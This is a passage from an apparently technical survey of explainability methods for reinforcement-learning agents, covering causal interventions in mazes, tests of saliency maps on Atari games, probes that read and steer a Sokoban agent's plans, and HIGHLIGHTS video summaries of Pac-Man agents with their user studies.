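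The analyst needs a simulator that can replay an episode with one thing changed. After watching the agent in a few situations, the analyst chooses a few variables that might matter and draws a causal graph of how they could influence the agent's behaviour. The analyst then estimates the graph's probabilities from simulated episodes, some with interventions. The graph can then be used to calculate the effect of an intervention, and the analyst can check the answer in the simulator.

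### Following the pill or the floor

In the main example, an agent walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turns left or right. A reward pill lies at one end of the crossbar, and reaching either end finishes the episode. The floor is grass or sand, and in ordinary mazes it always matches the pill's position. According to the results, grass goes with a pill on the left and sand with a pill on the right. (The paper's description of the maze has this pairing the other way round, which makes no difference to the argument.)

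Déletang and colleagues trained agent A only on these ordinary mazes and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill. In ordinary mazes, both agents reach the pill about 99% of the time, so an observer would naturally conclude that both go where the pill is.

In the causal graph, a hidden common cause sets both the floor, F, and the pill's location, R, either of which could influence the agent's turn, T. To separate their effects, the program draws an ordinary maze and then decides at random whether to move the pill to the other end, without changing the floor. In other trials, it changes the floor at random instead. The table gives the researchers' probability estimates from 1,000 episodes.

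| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maze, pill on the left: turns left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Ordinary maze, pill on the right: turns right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Analyst sets the pill on the left: turns left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Analyst sets the pill on the right: turns right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Analyst sets the floor to grass: turns left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Analyst sets the floor to sand: turns right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

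Agent B follows the pill, while Agent A follows the floor and finds the pill only about half the time once the floor and the pill no longer match.

The third row comes from a standard result called the adjustment formula:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f)

The sum runs over the two types of floor. Agent A turns left with probability 0.996 on grass and 1 − 0.987 = 0.013 on sand, almost regardless of the pill. In ordinary mazes, a pill on the left always comes with grass, so the observed probability of a left turn is 0.996. When the analyst places the pill, the floor is equally likely to be grass or sand, and the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.013, or about 0.50. The reported 0.536 would result if about 53% of the sampled mazes had grass.

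The experiment is still necessary because the formula requires the probability that the agent turns left on sand when the pill is on the left. Ordinary mazes never combine sand with a pill on the left, so an analyst can't learn this probability from ordinary episodes, however many they watch.

The result shows that agent A's turn depends on the floor, but does not determine the exact rule. "Left on grass, otherwise right" and "right on sand, otherwise left" both fit the table. Telling them apart would require a maze with a stone floor.

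The example is also easier than most real cases, because the researchers trained the flaw into agent A. They acknowledge that the floor was easy to spot by eye, that this won't generally be true, and that finding the right hypothesis takes ingenuity and a lot of labour. But having a hypothesis saves computation. A thousand episodes were enough to test one suspected cause, whereas the pendulum analysis used random action shifts in 10 million episodes to search for a pattern nobody had specified.

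### Pushing an agent to the other wall

Another of the paper's six experiments tests whether an agent stores information in its own memory or in its surroundings. The agent starts on a tile of grass or sand, which indicates whether the reward is at the left or right end of the maze. It then walks up a wide corridor. Because it can see only one tile around itself, the starting tile is out of sight by the time it has to turn.

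Déletang and colleagues compared an agent with a memory layer in its network to one without. Both reach the correct end at least 97% of the time, and both walk up the side of the corridor that leads to it. The second agent can succeed without internal memory because it can use its position to choose which way to turn, going left if it is near the left wall.

When the agent with memory is pushed to the opposite wall partway up the corridor, it still reaches the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without memory, the same intervention lowers the probability to 0.107 when the reward is on the left and 0.004 when it is on the right.

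The researchers knew that the second agent had no internal memory, so its failure mainly confirms that the test works. The first agent's result is more informative because an agent with a memory layer could still have learned to follow the wall, and recordings of its normal behaviour would not have shown this.

Tests like these are hard to run without a simulator. Déletang and colleagues consider an unknown agent observed only once, when one of two gates was open and the agent took a red pill instead of a green one. An analyst with a simulator could find out what the agent would have done with the other gate open by resetting the episode and opening that gate. To estimate this without a simulator, the researchers trained two reference agents, one to collect red pills and one to collect green, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. They calculated a probability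 of 0.992 that it would still have taken the red pill. This number depends almost entirely on the assumption that there are only two types of agent. The researchers say that meaningful counterfactual claims are impossible without a suitable reference population.

### Testing claims based on saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues used interventions to test the explanations researchers draw from saliency maps. Making such a map already involves an intervention, which is blurring part of the screen. But the game could never produce the blurred screen, so the network's reaction to it may reveal little about how the agent handles real situations. They therefore changed the state of the game itself and let the game draw the new screen. To do this they used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object.

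They also state each claim in a form that an experiment could contradict, naming the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that results. In the first test, the Breakout experiment described earlier, moving the bricks also changed the distance between the tunnel and the paddle. Because the bright patch might have depended on that distance, the researchers moved the ball and paddle to the left as well, but the original pattern still did not return. So neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explains the bright patch.

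The second test concerned the displayed score in Amidar. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same moves will always see the same scores. It could use the score to tell how far it has progressed along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals.
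- They held it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by between 1 and 20 at each step.

The agent collected less reward, so the saliency map had correctly marked the score as important to this agent. But the score's brightness on the map hardly changed and showed almost nothing about how much each alteration would harm the agent's play. For maps that measure the effect of hiding whole objects, the correlation between changes in reward and saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

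According to the paper's text, all but one of these correlations are statistically insignificant, but in its appendix only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. The correlations still give the maps little support, because even one of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The experiment doesn't confirm the theory of a memorised route either, because a score of 3,000 early in the game may disrupt the network simply by being unfamiliar.

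The third test examined why enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. One possible explanation was that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies nearer or farther away. In maps made by blurring the screen, closer enemies tended to be somewhat more salient during normal play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When they set the distance themselves, the relationship largely disappeared and was significant for only one enemy. In maps made by hiding objects, it was not significant for any enemy.

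Something other than distance probably produced the pattern in normal play. The researchers measured how saliency changed, not whether the agent moved away, so the test does not show that the agent ignores nearby enemies.

Such tests were needed because, in their survey of 90 papers, only 3 of 46 claims had further experimental support. Every claim treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. In 2016, for example, Zahavy and colleagues claimed without further experimental support that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would prove this wrong.

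Two of the three exceptions came from Annasamy and Sycara (2019). Saliency maps had led them to suspect that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they ran a simple test, placing an extra pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. This is better evidence of memorisation than the saliency maps, and Atrey and colleagues accordingly recommend using such maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them.

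### Reading planned moves from a network

Changing the game shows which features of the world an agent responds to, but not how its network turns them into moves. To study that, Bush and colleagues probed and altered the internal activity of their Sokoban agent. Its architecture, DRC, makes this easier than in many networks. DRC has three layers with memory, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, and each update is called a tick.

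Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two things for each square. One is the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the other is the direction in which the next box will leave it. In both cases the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. For each answer k, a linear probe multiplies the square's 32 numbers, g, by 32 learned weights, wₖ, and adds up the results:

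score for k = wₖ · g

Each probe predicts the answer with the highest score. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". They therefore used an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions, and averaged it over the five answers.

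For box movements, a probe that reads a single position in the second layer scores about 0.93 out of 1, while a probe that sees only the matching square of the board scores about 0.25. A low score for the board is expected, since one square contains little information about where a box will go. With a patch of nine squares, the difference is still large, at about 0.95 for the network and 0.52 for the board.

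Drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions form routes that connect boxes to targets. The routes grow over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In several examples, the network first contains a short route that would block a corridor, then replaces it with a longer one that works. When the researchers removed a wall during play to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not others.

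Another experiment supports the idea that this is a search. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box and target at the far end. They made the agent wait up to five steps before it moved. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half the levels without waiting, but with a corridor of 14 squares it needed to wait three steps to do the same. A longer corridor should take more time if the plan spreads backwards along it a few squares at a time.

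### Changing the plan

The probes' weights also provide a way to alter the plan. To make the network represent answer k for a square, Bush and colleagues add the corresponding weights to its activity there:

new g = g + wₖ

They tested this in 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. The intervention added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and added the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent took it. It counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, the researchers also tried adding random weights of similar size.

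| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe / random | Box's route: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The probe weights are far more effective than the random weights, which is strong evidence that the network uses the information the probes pick out. The comparison was necessary because random weights can also work. With only two routes available, disturbing the network's activity along one is sometimes enough to send the agent along the other. The results also varied greatly between the five sets of random weights.

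In a second set of 200 levels with blockable corridors, the agent solved none unless it had time to wait. Adding the right step or push to its plan let it solve levels without waiting, a result that disruption is less likely to explain. But changing only the planned push in the second layer worked no better with the probe weights than with random ones.

Bush and colleagues also found that the plan becomes readable at about the point in training when the agent starts to benefit from extra time. This timing is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together during training.

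These experiments require access to the network's activity while the agent plays, which a company may not give to outsiders. It also helped that the network's memory is laid out like the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each square. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and preliminary results from a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in other environments.

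### From probes to the network's own weights

A probe can predict the agent's moves partly from activity that is only correlated with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained network with the same architecture and found they could read much of its plan without probes.

The three layers contain 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. In many of them, a high number on a square means a box there will be pushed in a particular direction. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and classified 59 as path channels, which hold planned movements of the boxes or the agent. They could not interpret 21 of the others.

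To test the classification, they erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step while letting the network recalculate those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 remaining channels. Because there are more path channels, they also erased a random 37 of them, which lowered the share by 41.3%. The long-term plan is therefore mostly, though perhaps not entirely, in the path channels.

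Taufeeque and colleagues then used 10,000 recorded steps to try to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Changing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, only slightly more than the 82.5% for a box probe. The gap was much larger for the agent's own movement, where the channels worked in 53.2% of cases and the probe in 20.7%. They conclude that the probes relied partly on channels that correlate with the plan but don't control it. One set of channels reached 99.7%, but these pass the chosen action to the network's output, so changing them reveals little about planning.

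The agent probe's low score is compatible with the success rates of over 90% that Bush and colleagues obtained. They used a different network, and steering an agent towards a second workable path is probably easier than forcing an arbitrary change of action at a given moment.

Because single channels represent the paths, the researchers could also study how the network's weights build a plan. Some weights copy activity from one square to the next in a channel's direction, extending a path forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. Other weights make competing directions suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both plans stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels.

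They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and a network trained on 10 × 10 boards then solved a 40 × 40 level. The test is demanding because the change followed from their account of what those weights do, though it covers only one level. They found similar weights in four other trained networks.

Taufeeque and colleagues also describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The evidence that the network searches internally is good. Their suggestion that the path channels act as a learned value function is more debatable, because the numbers in those channels do not reflect a path's length.

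According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network chooses the shorter of two routes because the two ends of that plan usually meet first, and the completed plan then suppresses the other. They used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer route instead. The agent loses 0.1 points for every move in Sokoban, and this penalty may well explain why training produced a network that works this way, but the network does not appear to compare the total penalties of the two routes when it chooses.

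## Video highlights of Pac-Man agents

To learn how one Sokoban network plans, Taufeeque and colleagues had to inspect 96 channels by hand. Someone who only needs to choose between two agents, or decide how much freedom to give one, would probably rather watch them act. But an agent can go a long time without doing anything interesting, such as when a self-driving car sits in traffic for an hour, and a viewer whose attention drifts may miss the important moments. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) presents an algorithm that finds these moments and turns them into a short video. Researchers still compare newer summaries with it, as in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

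Each clip records something the agent did, so it can't misrepresent the agent's behaviour the way a hand-drawn graph or a surrogate policy can. It can still mislead viewers by what it leaves out, so the central problem is choosing which clips to show.

### Which moments to show

Amir and Amir choose k clips from recordings of the agent instead of k separate states. Each clip consists of l consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them. They use clips because viewers learn little from one second of a car's driving without seeing what came before and after.

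A selection could favour states that the agent meets often, states that differ from one another, or states in which much depends on the agent's choice. The basic algorithm uses only the last of these criteria. Its measure of a state's importance is the gap in Q-values that came to 8 in the corridor game:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If two city streets lead to the destination at about the same time, the choice between them has low importance. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the choice at the exit has high importance.

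Researchers first used this measure to train agents, not to explain them. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, credit it to Clouse, who used it to estimate a learning agent's confidence. Torrey and Taylor calculated it from the Q-values of a fully trained agent to decide when that agent should advise a beginner agent. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, found that beginner agents generally learned Pac-Man slightly faster if they received their 1,000 pieces of advice in important states instead of all at the start. In a StarCraft exercise, the difference was not significant. These results suggest that the measure can be used to find moments that matter for an agent's score, but not that seeing those moments would help a person understand the agent.

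### How the algorithm picks its clips

In Amir and Amir's experiments, a summary consists of 5 clips of 40 states each, and the program chooses them while the agent plays 50 games. It works through the following steps:

1. After every move, the program adds the state and action to a running record of the last 40, and calculates the state's importance from the agent's Q-values.
2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the program starts a new clip around this state. If the summary is full, it does so only when the state is more important than the least important one in the summary, whose clip it then discards.
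3. The program lets the game continue for 10 more states. The finished clip contains the 29 states before the important one, the important one itself and the 10 after it.
4. It waits until 50 states have passed since the important one before it considers another, which prevents the clips from overlapping.

A well-played game lasts about 2,000 moves, so 50 such games contain about 100,000 states, of which the viewer sees 200. Pac-Man needs four moves to get from one dot to the next, so a clip covers a distance of at most about ten dots.

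Choosing clips during play saves memory and time, but the wait in the last step can make the program miss the best moment. Suppose the least important state in the summary scores 190, and importance rises from 200 to 600 over 20 moves as a ghost closes in on Pac-Man. The program adds the state that scores 200 and skips the one that scores 600, so the clip ends halfway through the chase. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm could easily work from complete recordings instead, which would let it find the peak before choosing a clip.

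### An easy state that looks important

The Q-values in this example are invented. The last column is the largest value minus the smallest.

| Situation | Up | Down | Left | Right | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ghost is just above Pac-Man | 300 | 900 | 890 | 880 | 600 |
| A ghost that Pac-Man can eat is escaping to the left | 780 | 790 | 1,000 | 800 | 220 |
| Only ordinary dots are nearby | wall | wall | 810 | 800 | 10 |

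A summary with room for one clip would show the dangerous ghost, even though that state is easy because three of the four moves are about equally good and the agent only has to avoid the fourth. If the agent never walks into ghosts, the action valued at 300 plays no part in its behaviour, and without it the state's importance would be 20. Catching the escaping ghost requires one particular move, but that state's importance is little more than a third of the dangerous-ghost state's original score.

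The first state is still worth showing to someone who doesn't yet know whether the agent avoids ghosts, but it is less useful for comparing two agents that both do. Pac-Man never has more than four possible actions, but the problem gets worse as that number grows, since a longer list is more likely to include a terrible action. Amir and Amir acknowledge this and suggest that the measure may not make sense for agents with many possible actions.

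One replacement they propose is the variance of the Q-values. Taylor and colleagues had already tried this, along with the average absolute deviation from the mean, because the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values ignores the values in between. Neither measure significantly changed how well their Pac-Man beginners learned.

Using the variance or average deviation wouldn't solve the problem in the table either. A state with Q-values of 900, 900, 900 and 300 has one bad move, while a state with values of 900, 300, 300 and 300 has only one good move. Yet both have a gap of 600 between the highest and lowest values, a variance of 67,500 and an average deviation of 225. Subtracting the second-highest value from the highest distinguishes them, giving 0 for the first state and 600 for the second. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) uses this measure. But it also gives 0 for a state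 with values of 900, 900, 300 and 300, where half the available moves are bad. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) proposes also taking into account how close the agent is to its goal.

A high score also doesn't mean that the agent is trying to reach the state. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from a small version of Pac-Man in which the agent had to eat ordinary food but lost points for eating a pill. The measure picked out states right next to the pill because the agent had a lot to lose there. A viewer who took those states for the agent's goals would have misunderstood the task.

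### Adding variety

The most important states in a game are often alike, so a summary may show nearly the same scene five times. Amir and Amir therefore developed a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary rather than with the least important one.

Suppose a summary with room for two clips contains the dangerous ghost (importance 600) and the escaping ghost (220), and the agent then meets another dangerous ghost (500). The basic algorithm compares 500 with 220 and drops the escaping ghost, so the viewer sees Pac-Man avoid a ghost twice. The diverse variant compares the new state with the most similar one in the summary, the first dangerous ghost, and rejects it because 500 is less than 600. The viewer then sees Pac-Man avoid one ghost and chase another. The variant needs a measure of similarity, such as the distance between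 two states' lists of features.

### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested both algorithms with agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. A dot is worth 10 points and a power pill 50. The pill also lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time, for 200 points each. At other times the ghosts are dangerous, chasing Pac-Man 80% of the time and moving at random otherwise.

They trained three agents. The one trained for 200 episodes scored 2,262 points on average, the one trained for 400 scored 2,732, and the one trained for 2,000 scored 3,826. Torrey and Taylor report scores of 250 for random moves and 5,600 for a perfect game, so even the weakest agent had learned a good deal.

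Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules, passed a quiz and then watched summaries of two agents side by side. The clips did not show the score. Participants chose which agent should play on their behalf, and each correct choice earned them 10 cents on top of a payment of $1.50. Everyone judged all three pairs of agents with each type of summary.

The first experiment, with 40 people, compared the basic highlights with two simpler summaries. One used the agent's opening clips, as if the viewer had watched from the start until time ran out. The other used random clips, which mostly show common situations. The second experiment, with 48 people, compared the basic highlights, the diverse variant and random clips.

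Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones, and the odds ratio is the odds under one method divided by the odds under another. If half the choices were correct under the weaker method, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean 70% were correct under the better one. A ratio of 4.2 would mean 81%, and 12.09 would mean 92%.

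| Experiment | Comparison | Pairs of agents | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highlights against opening clips | All | 12.09 |
| 1 | Highlights against random clips | All | 2.38 |
| 2 | Highlights against random clips | All | 3.06 |
| 2 | Diverse highlights against random clips | All | 5.15 |
| 2 | Diverse against basic highlights | 200 and 400 episodes | 4.2 |

All five differences are statistically significant. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for the second row, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.008, which is still significant.

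Random clips are the more demanding comparison, and the highlights' advantage over them in the first experiment is small by the scale that Amir and Amir use. When each pair of agents was analyzed separately, the advantage was significant only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weakest agents were too similar to tell apart with any of the summaries, while the strongest and weakest were so different that random clips were enough. In the second experiment, the basic highlights did better than random clips for every pair, as they did when the data from both experiments were combined. There is therefore fairly good evidence that highlights are better than random clips for these three agents.

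The number of participants makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Different people could see different random clips, but everyone apparently saw the same highlights video of a given agent. If so, the results for the basic highlights depend on only three videos. Because the ghosts move partly at random, another 50 games might have produced videos that made the better agent easier or harder to recognise. Making several videos of each agent and dividing them among the participants would have shown how much the choice of games matters.

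### How genuine clips misled people

The opening clips were particularly misleading for the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 episodes, which should have been the easiest pair to judge. Amir and Amir think this was because the better agent took more risks early in the game. One participant wrote that its game would end first because it "made some risky turns".

The best agent could escape from ghosts, eat a power pill and then eat the ghosts. The highlights and some of the random clips showed this skill, but the opening clips did not. People who watched the opening may have seen the danger from ghosts without seeing the points the agent could gain by eating them. This explanation fits the participants' comments, but the researchers did not test it, for example by adding one clip of the agent eating ghosts to the opening.

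A single event could also help people choose correctly. When comparing the two weakest agents, participants who saw the diverse highlights often mentioned that a ghost caught the 200-episode agent, or that the 400-episode agent ate ghosts. This probably explains much of the diverse variant's advantage for that pair. But a game ends only when a ghost catches Pac-Man or time runs out, so the better agent must sometimes get caught too. If the summary had shown the better agent being caught instead, the same reasoning would have led participants to choose the wrong one.

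Amir and Amir recognise that viewers may give too much weight to specific events, and suggest telling them how likely each situation is. For instance, a caption could show that ghosts caught one agent in 45 of its 50 games and the other in 38. The program could count these games while choosing the clips.

### Confidence and preference

People were not reliably more confident when they were more accurate. In the first experiment, participants judged the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes more accurately from highlights than from random clips, but were no more confident. They were more confident with highlights for one of the other two pairs and with random clips for the other. The paper describes both of these pairs as the easiest, so one of the labels must be wrong.

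The second experiment also had mixed results. Participants chose better with the basic highlights than with random clips, but again were no more confident. Compared with the basic highlights, the diverse highlights made participants more confident for both the hardest and the easiest pair, but significantly more accurate only for the hardest.

Amir and Amir suggest that people consider a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it omits. This is plausible, since five clips of confident play don't show that the agent fails elsewhere. However, these results compare average confidence between types of summary, so they don't establish whether, among people who saw the same type, the more confident were more often right.

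Participants also compared two summaries of the same agent and rated which was more helpful on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 strongly favoured the highlights. In the first experiment, the median rating was 6 against the opening clips and 5 against random clips. The preference was significant only for the 2,000-episode agent, where the medians were 7 and 6. That agent had more skills to show, and its Q-values were probably more accurate, so the algorithm may have chosen better clips. For the 400-episode agent, people leaned towards the diverse highlights over the basic ones, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.1).

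### Better, but not why

Participants could recognise the better player without knowing why it was better. They did not have to predict an agent's actions, identify its goals or work with it. Amir and colleagues list these tasks as separate tests of a summary.

The program runs 50 games to make each summary, and comparing the average scores from those games would be an easier and more reliable way to find the higher-scoring agent than watching the clips. Amir and Amir reasonably hid the scores to test what people learned from the behaviour. Outside an experiment, though, highlights are most useful when the score leaves out something the viewer cares about, such as how close a car drives to cyclists, and the study has no task of this kind.

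None of the three agents was a deep network. Each calculated its Q-values as a weighted sum of seven features:

Q(s, a) = w₀ + w₁f₁(s, a) + … + w₇f₇(s, a)

The features describe things like the distances to other objects in the maze after a particular move. An expert could at least read the eight weights, unlike those of a deep network. The algorithm itself needs only a simulator and Q-values, and a DQN also provides Q-values. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) later applied the diverse variant to deep agents.

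### When the agent's own values hide its weaknesses

The algorithm relies on the agent's own Q-values, which are estimates and may be wrong. Suppose an agent has not learned that ghosts are dangerous. With a ghost just above Pac-Man, its Q-values might be 820, 810, 805 and 800. The state's importance is then 20 instead of 600, and the algorithm will probably leave the state out. The summary would then omit the agent's worst fault, because the error that causes the fault also lowers the state's importance.

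Torrey and Taylor avoided this problem by using the values of a fully trained teacher to judge which states mattered for a beginner. HIGHLIGHTS has no such teacher, so for a half-trained agent the measure works more like a sign of confidence, as Clouse originally used it. A weak agent's fatal mistake can still appear in the video, as one did for the 200-episode agent, but the algorithm does not search for mistakes. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the clips HIGHLIGHTS finds as representative of the agent's best performance, so someone looking for the agent's limits would need different clips.

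Amir and Amir accept that low-quality agents may fail to recognise states that people would consider important, and propose combining the importance values of several agents. This would help if at least some of them had learned about the danger, but, as *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, Q-values are difficult to compare between agents. If one agent's values were ten times as large as another's, a simple average would mostly reflect the larger values. The basic algorithm avoids this problem because it ranks states for only one agent, and doubling all of that agent's Q-values would not change the ranking.

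Researchers could solve the problem more directly with a simulator. They could reload a state, force each available action in turn, let the agent play on and record the points it actually earned. A move into the ghost would receive a low value even if the agent had not learned to expect one. This would take far more computation than reading the Q-values, but researchers could limit it to a sample of states, including the last few before each death.

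Even with accurate values, separate summaries may not show how two good agents differ. Amitai and Amir point out that both agents may rate the same states as most important and act the same way in them, so their videos look alike although their policies differ in many other states.

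## Highlights of deep agents with saliency maps, reward components and disagreements

Several studies after HIGHLIGHTS combined clips of deep agents with information about individual decisions, such as a saliency map or a breakdown of the rewards the agent expected. Some varied the clips and the added information separately, which lets us compare how much each helps.

### Saliency maps on top of the clips

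Huber and colleagues trained three DQNs to play the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man from screen pixels. One agent received the game's ordinary rewards. Another received rewards only for eating power pills, and the third had an extra penalty of 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

Huber and colleagues had to change how HIGHLIGHTS measures importance. The Atari joystick allows nine actions, and some overlap, since "left" and "up-left" often move Pac-Man the same way. Two of the three agents largely avoided certain actions, so their Q-values for those actions could be arbitrarily low. They therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value, rather than the lowest, from the highest. This avoids those values, but the importance score is zero whenever the two best actions are equally good, which is likely when two joystick positions do the same thing.

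Huber and colleagues made the saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that contributed positively to it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, a neuron with a share of 0.9 and two inputs that contributed 6 and 3 passes back 0.6 and 0.3. Between the convolutional layers, which process the image, they passed the whole share to the largest contributor, which makes the bright areas smaller. They overlaid the maps on the video in green.

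The study had 133 participants in four groups. Two groups watched highlights chosen for importance and variety, and two watched random clips. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps. Each summary had five clips, and the researchers hid the score.

In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. They gained points for identifying the agent's goal and the information it relied on, and lost points for selecting wrong objects. In the second task, they chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, so guessing would be right half the time.

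| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score, all three agents | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Highlights | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Highlights | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Without saliency maps, people who saw highlights had higher object scores (p = 0.008) and chose the better agent more often (p = 0.014) than people who saw random clips. The random-clip group did little better than guessing when choosing between agents. With maps, highlights still raised the object score (p = 0.00003), but the difference in choosing the better agent was not significant.

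The maps produced no significant improvement in either task. The closest result was a rise from 54% to 65% among people who saw random clips (p = 0.062). In the object task, the maps may even have done harm, because the score with random clips fell by half. The researchers tested only for an improvement and found p = 0.965, so a test for a decline would have given about 0.035. This is weak evidence, since nobody had predicted a decline, but it makes it harder to argue that saliency maps do no harm.

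The written descriptions were more encouraging. Among people who saw highlights, those with maps scored 2.13, compared with 1.50 for those without (p = 0.088). The gain came mainly from people who noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Highlights helped people identify goals, such as eating power pills. In a shorter account of the study, Huber and colleagues conclude that clips convey an agent's intentions, while maps show where it directs its attention.

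The conclusion about attention depends on an answer key that two of the researchers wrote in advance, which counted Pac-Man's surroundings as the agents' main source of information. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet establish how an agent really reasons. If they relied on saliency maps for this part of the key, the higher score shows that people could read the maps, but not that the maps accurately described the network. Atrey and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt the maps' accuracy.

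### Why the maps helped so little

Huber and colleagues mostly blame the presentation. The green areas move and change during a video, so viewers can easily lose track of them, and fewer than a third of participants' justifications in the first task mentioned them. Laypeople also found the maps hard to interpret. In pilot studies, some thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what mattered. Even viewers who read the map correctly have to work out how the highlighted areas affect a long sequence of moves, which is harder than seeing why a program labelled a photo as a cat.

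Participants with AI training may have found this easier. With highlights and maps, they chose the better agent in 2.5 of 3 comparisons on average, compared with 1.6 with highlights alone. But these groups had only four and five people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Another reason is that the maps hardly depend on the action. The researchers tested the maps by replacing the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. The maps changed, but the last layers, which turn what the network has detected into separate values for each action, had too little influence on them. A map that looks much the same for "left" and "right" can't explain why the agent went left instead of right. Pausing the video or adding a caption would not fix this, so it is probably a more serious problem than how the maps were presented.

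### Breaking a Q-value into its parts

Reward decomposition explains a choice by showing which kinds of reward the agent expects from it. The network has a separate output for each kind of reward, and the agent adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total, as usual. Van Seijen and colleagues introduced this design in 2017 to make learning more efficient, and Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed using the parts as explanations in 2019.

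Suppose a driving agent receives rewards for changing lanes, for speed and for being in the right-hand lane. In one state, it has these (invented) Q-values for two of its actions:

| Action | Changing lanes | Speed | Right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 6 | 2 | 30 | 38 |
| Speed up | 5 | 7 | 20 | 32 |
| Difference | +1 | −5 | +10 | +6 |

The agent moves right because it expects 10 more points from the right-hand lane, which outweighs the 5 points it gives up in speed. A clip would show only the car moving right, which an agent trained mainly to change lanes might also do.

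The agent uses these predicted rewards to choose, so they can't contradict its choice in the way a surrogate can. But the predictions may be wrong, and they don't show what in the input led to them. For example, the network may predict a large reward in the right-hand lane because the lane is empty or because of some irrelevant detail. The method also only works for agents trained with separate outputs, so it can't explain an existing ordinary DQN.

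### Components against clips

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) repeated the four-group design with reward components instead of saliency maps. The study had 127 participants for a simulated highway and 159 for Atari Pac-Man. The highway agents had different rewards. For example, one received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Participants were shown pairs of rewards and asked which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.

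The groups without reward components watched short videos. The groups with reward components saw a still image from the middle of each clip and a bar chart, because the bars would have changed too quickly in a video. Any benefit of the bars therefore had to make up for the missing movement.

| Change | Highway | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Components instead of video, random states | Better (p = 0.014) | Better (p < 0.001) |
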